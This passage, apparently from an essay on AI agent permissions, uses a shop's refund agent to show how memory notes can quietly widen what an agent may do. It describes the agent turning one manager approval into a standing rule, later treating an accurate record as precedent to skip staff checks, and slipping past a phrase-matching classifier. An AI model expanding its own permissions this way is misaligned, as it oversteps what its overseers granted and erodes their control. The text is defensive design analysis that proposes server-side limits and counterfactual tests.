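The hardest changes to classify are those whose effect doesn't match their form. Suppose a manager tells the refund agent to pay a loyal customer $120 without the usual staff check. The agent then stores the note "Refunds up to $200 for loyal customers don't need a staff check." Under a rule like NanoClaw's, the agent can save this one line of memory without asking, even though it turns one approval into a lasting permission that the manager never gave.

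The note has no effect if the payment service enforces the $50 limit, because the service refuses any larger payment whatever the agent believes. But if the limit exists only in the agent's instructions and the service accepts up to $200, the note removes the only barrier to payments between $50 and $200. The shop should therefore keep payment limits where neither the agent's memory nor its instructions can change them.

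A classifier could reject notes that contain phrases such as "don't need a check", but an agent could easily evade it without intending to deceive. For example, the agent might store an accurate record: "On 3 May the manager approved $120 for a loyal customer without a staff check." This record grants no permission, but some weeks later the agent may read it as a precedent and pay the next loyal customer without a staff check.

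Some software makes this inference deliberately. flux7's *Approval flow*, which covers single tool calls, lets a call proceed without asking again after three or more past approvals. Three approvals are weak evidence of a general permission. A person who would approve only 37% of such calls would still approve all three in a random sample 5% of the time. Three approvals are also no evidence that the person meant to stop being asked.

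A better test is for the gate to run the agent with and without the note on requests that should go to staff, including refunds just above the limit and customers who mention earlier exceptions. If the agent takes any action with the note that it would have passed to staff without it, the note has changed a permission, which the grant for memory does not cover. The 3 May record could fail this test even though it is accurate.

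The test can still miss a note that matters only in a situation nobody tried, or only together with another note. If there is a good reason to change the limit, the manager should set the new amount and an end date in the payment service. The agent's memory can then mention the new limit without being the source of it.
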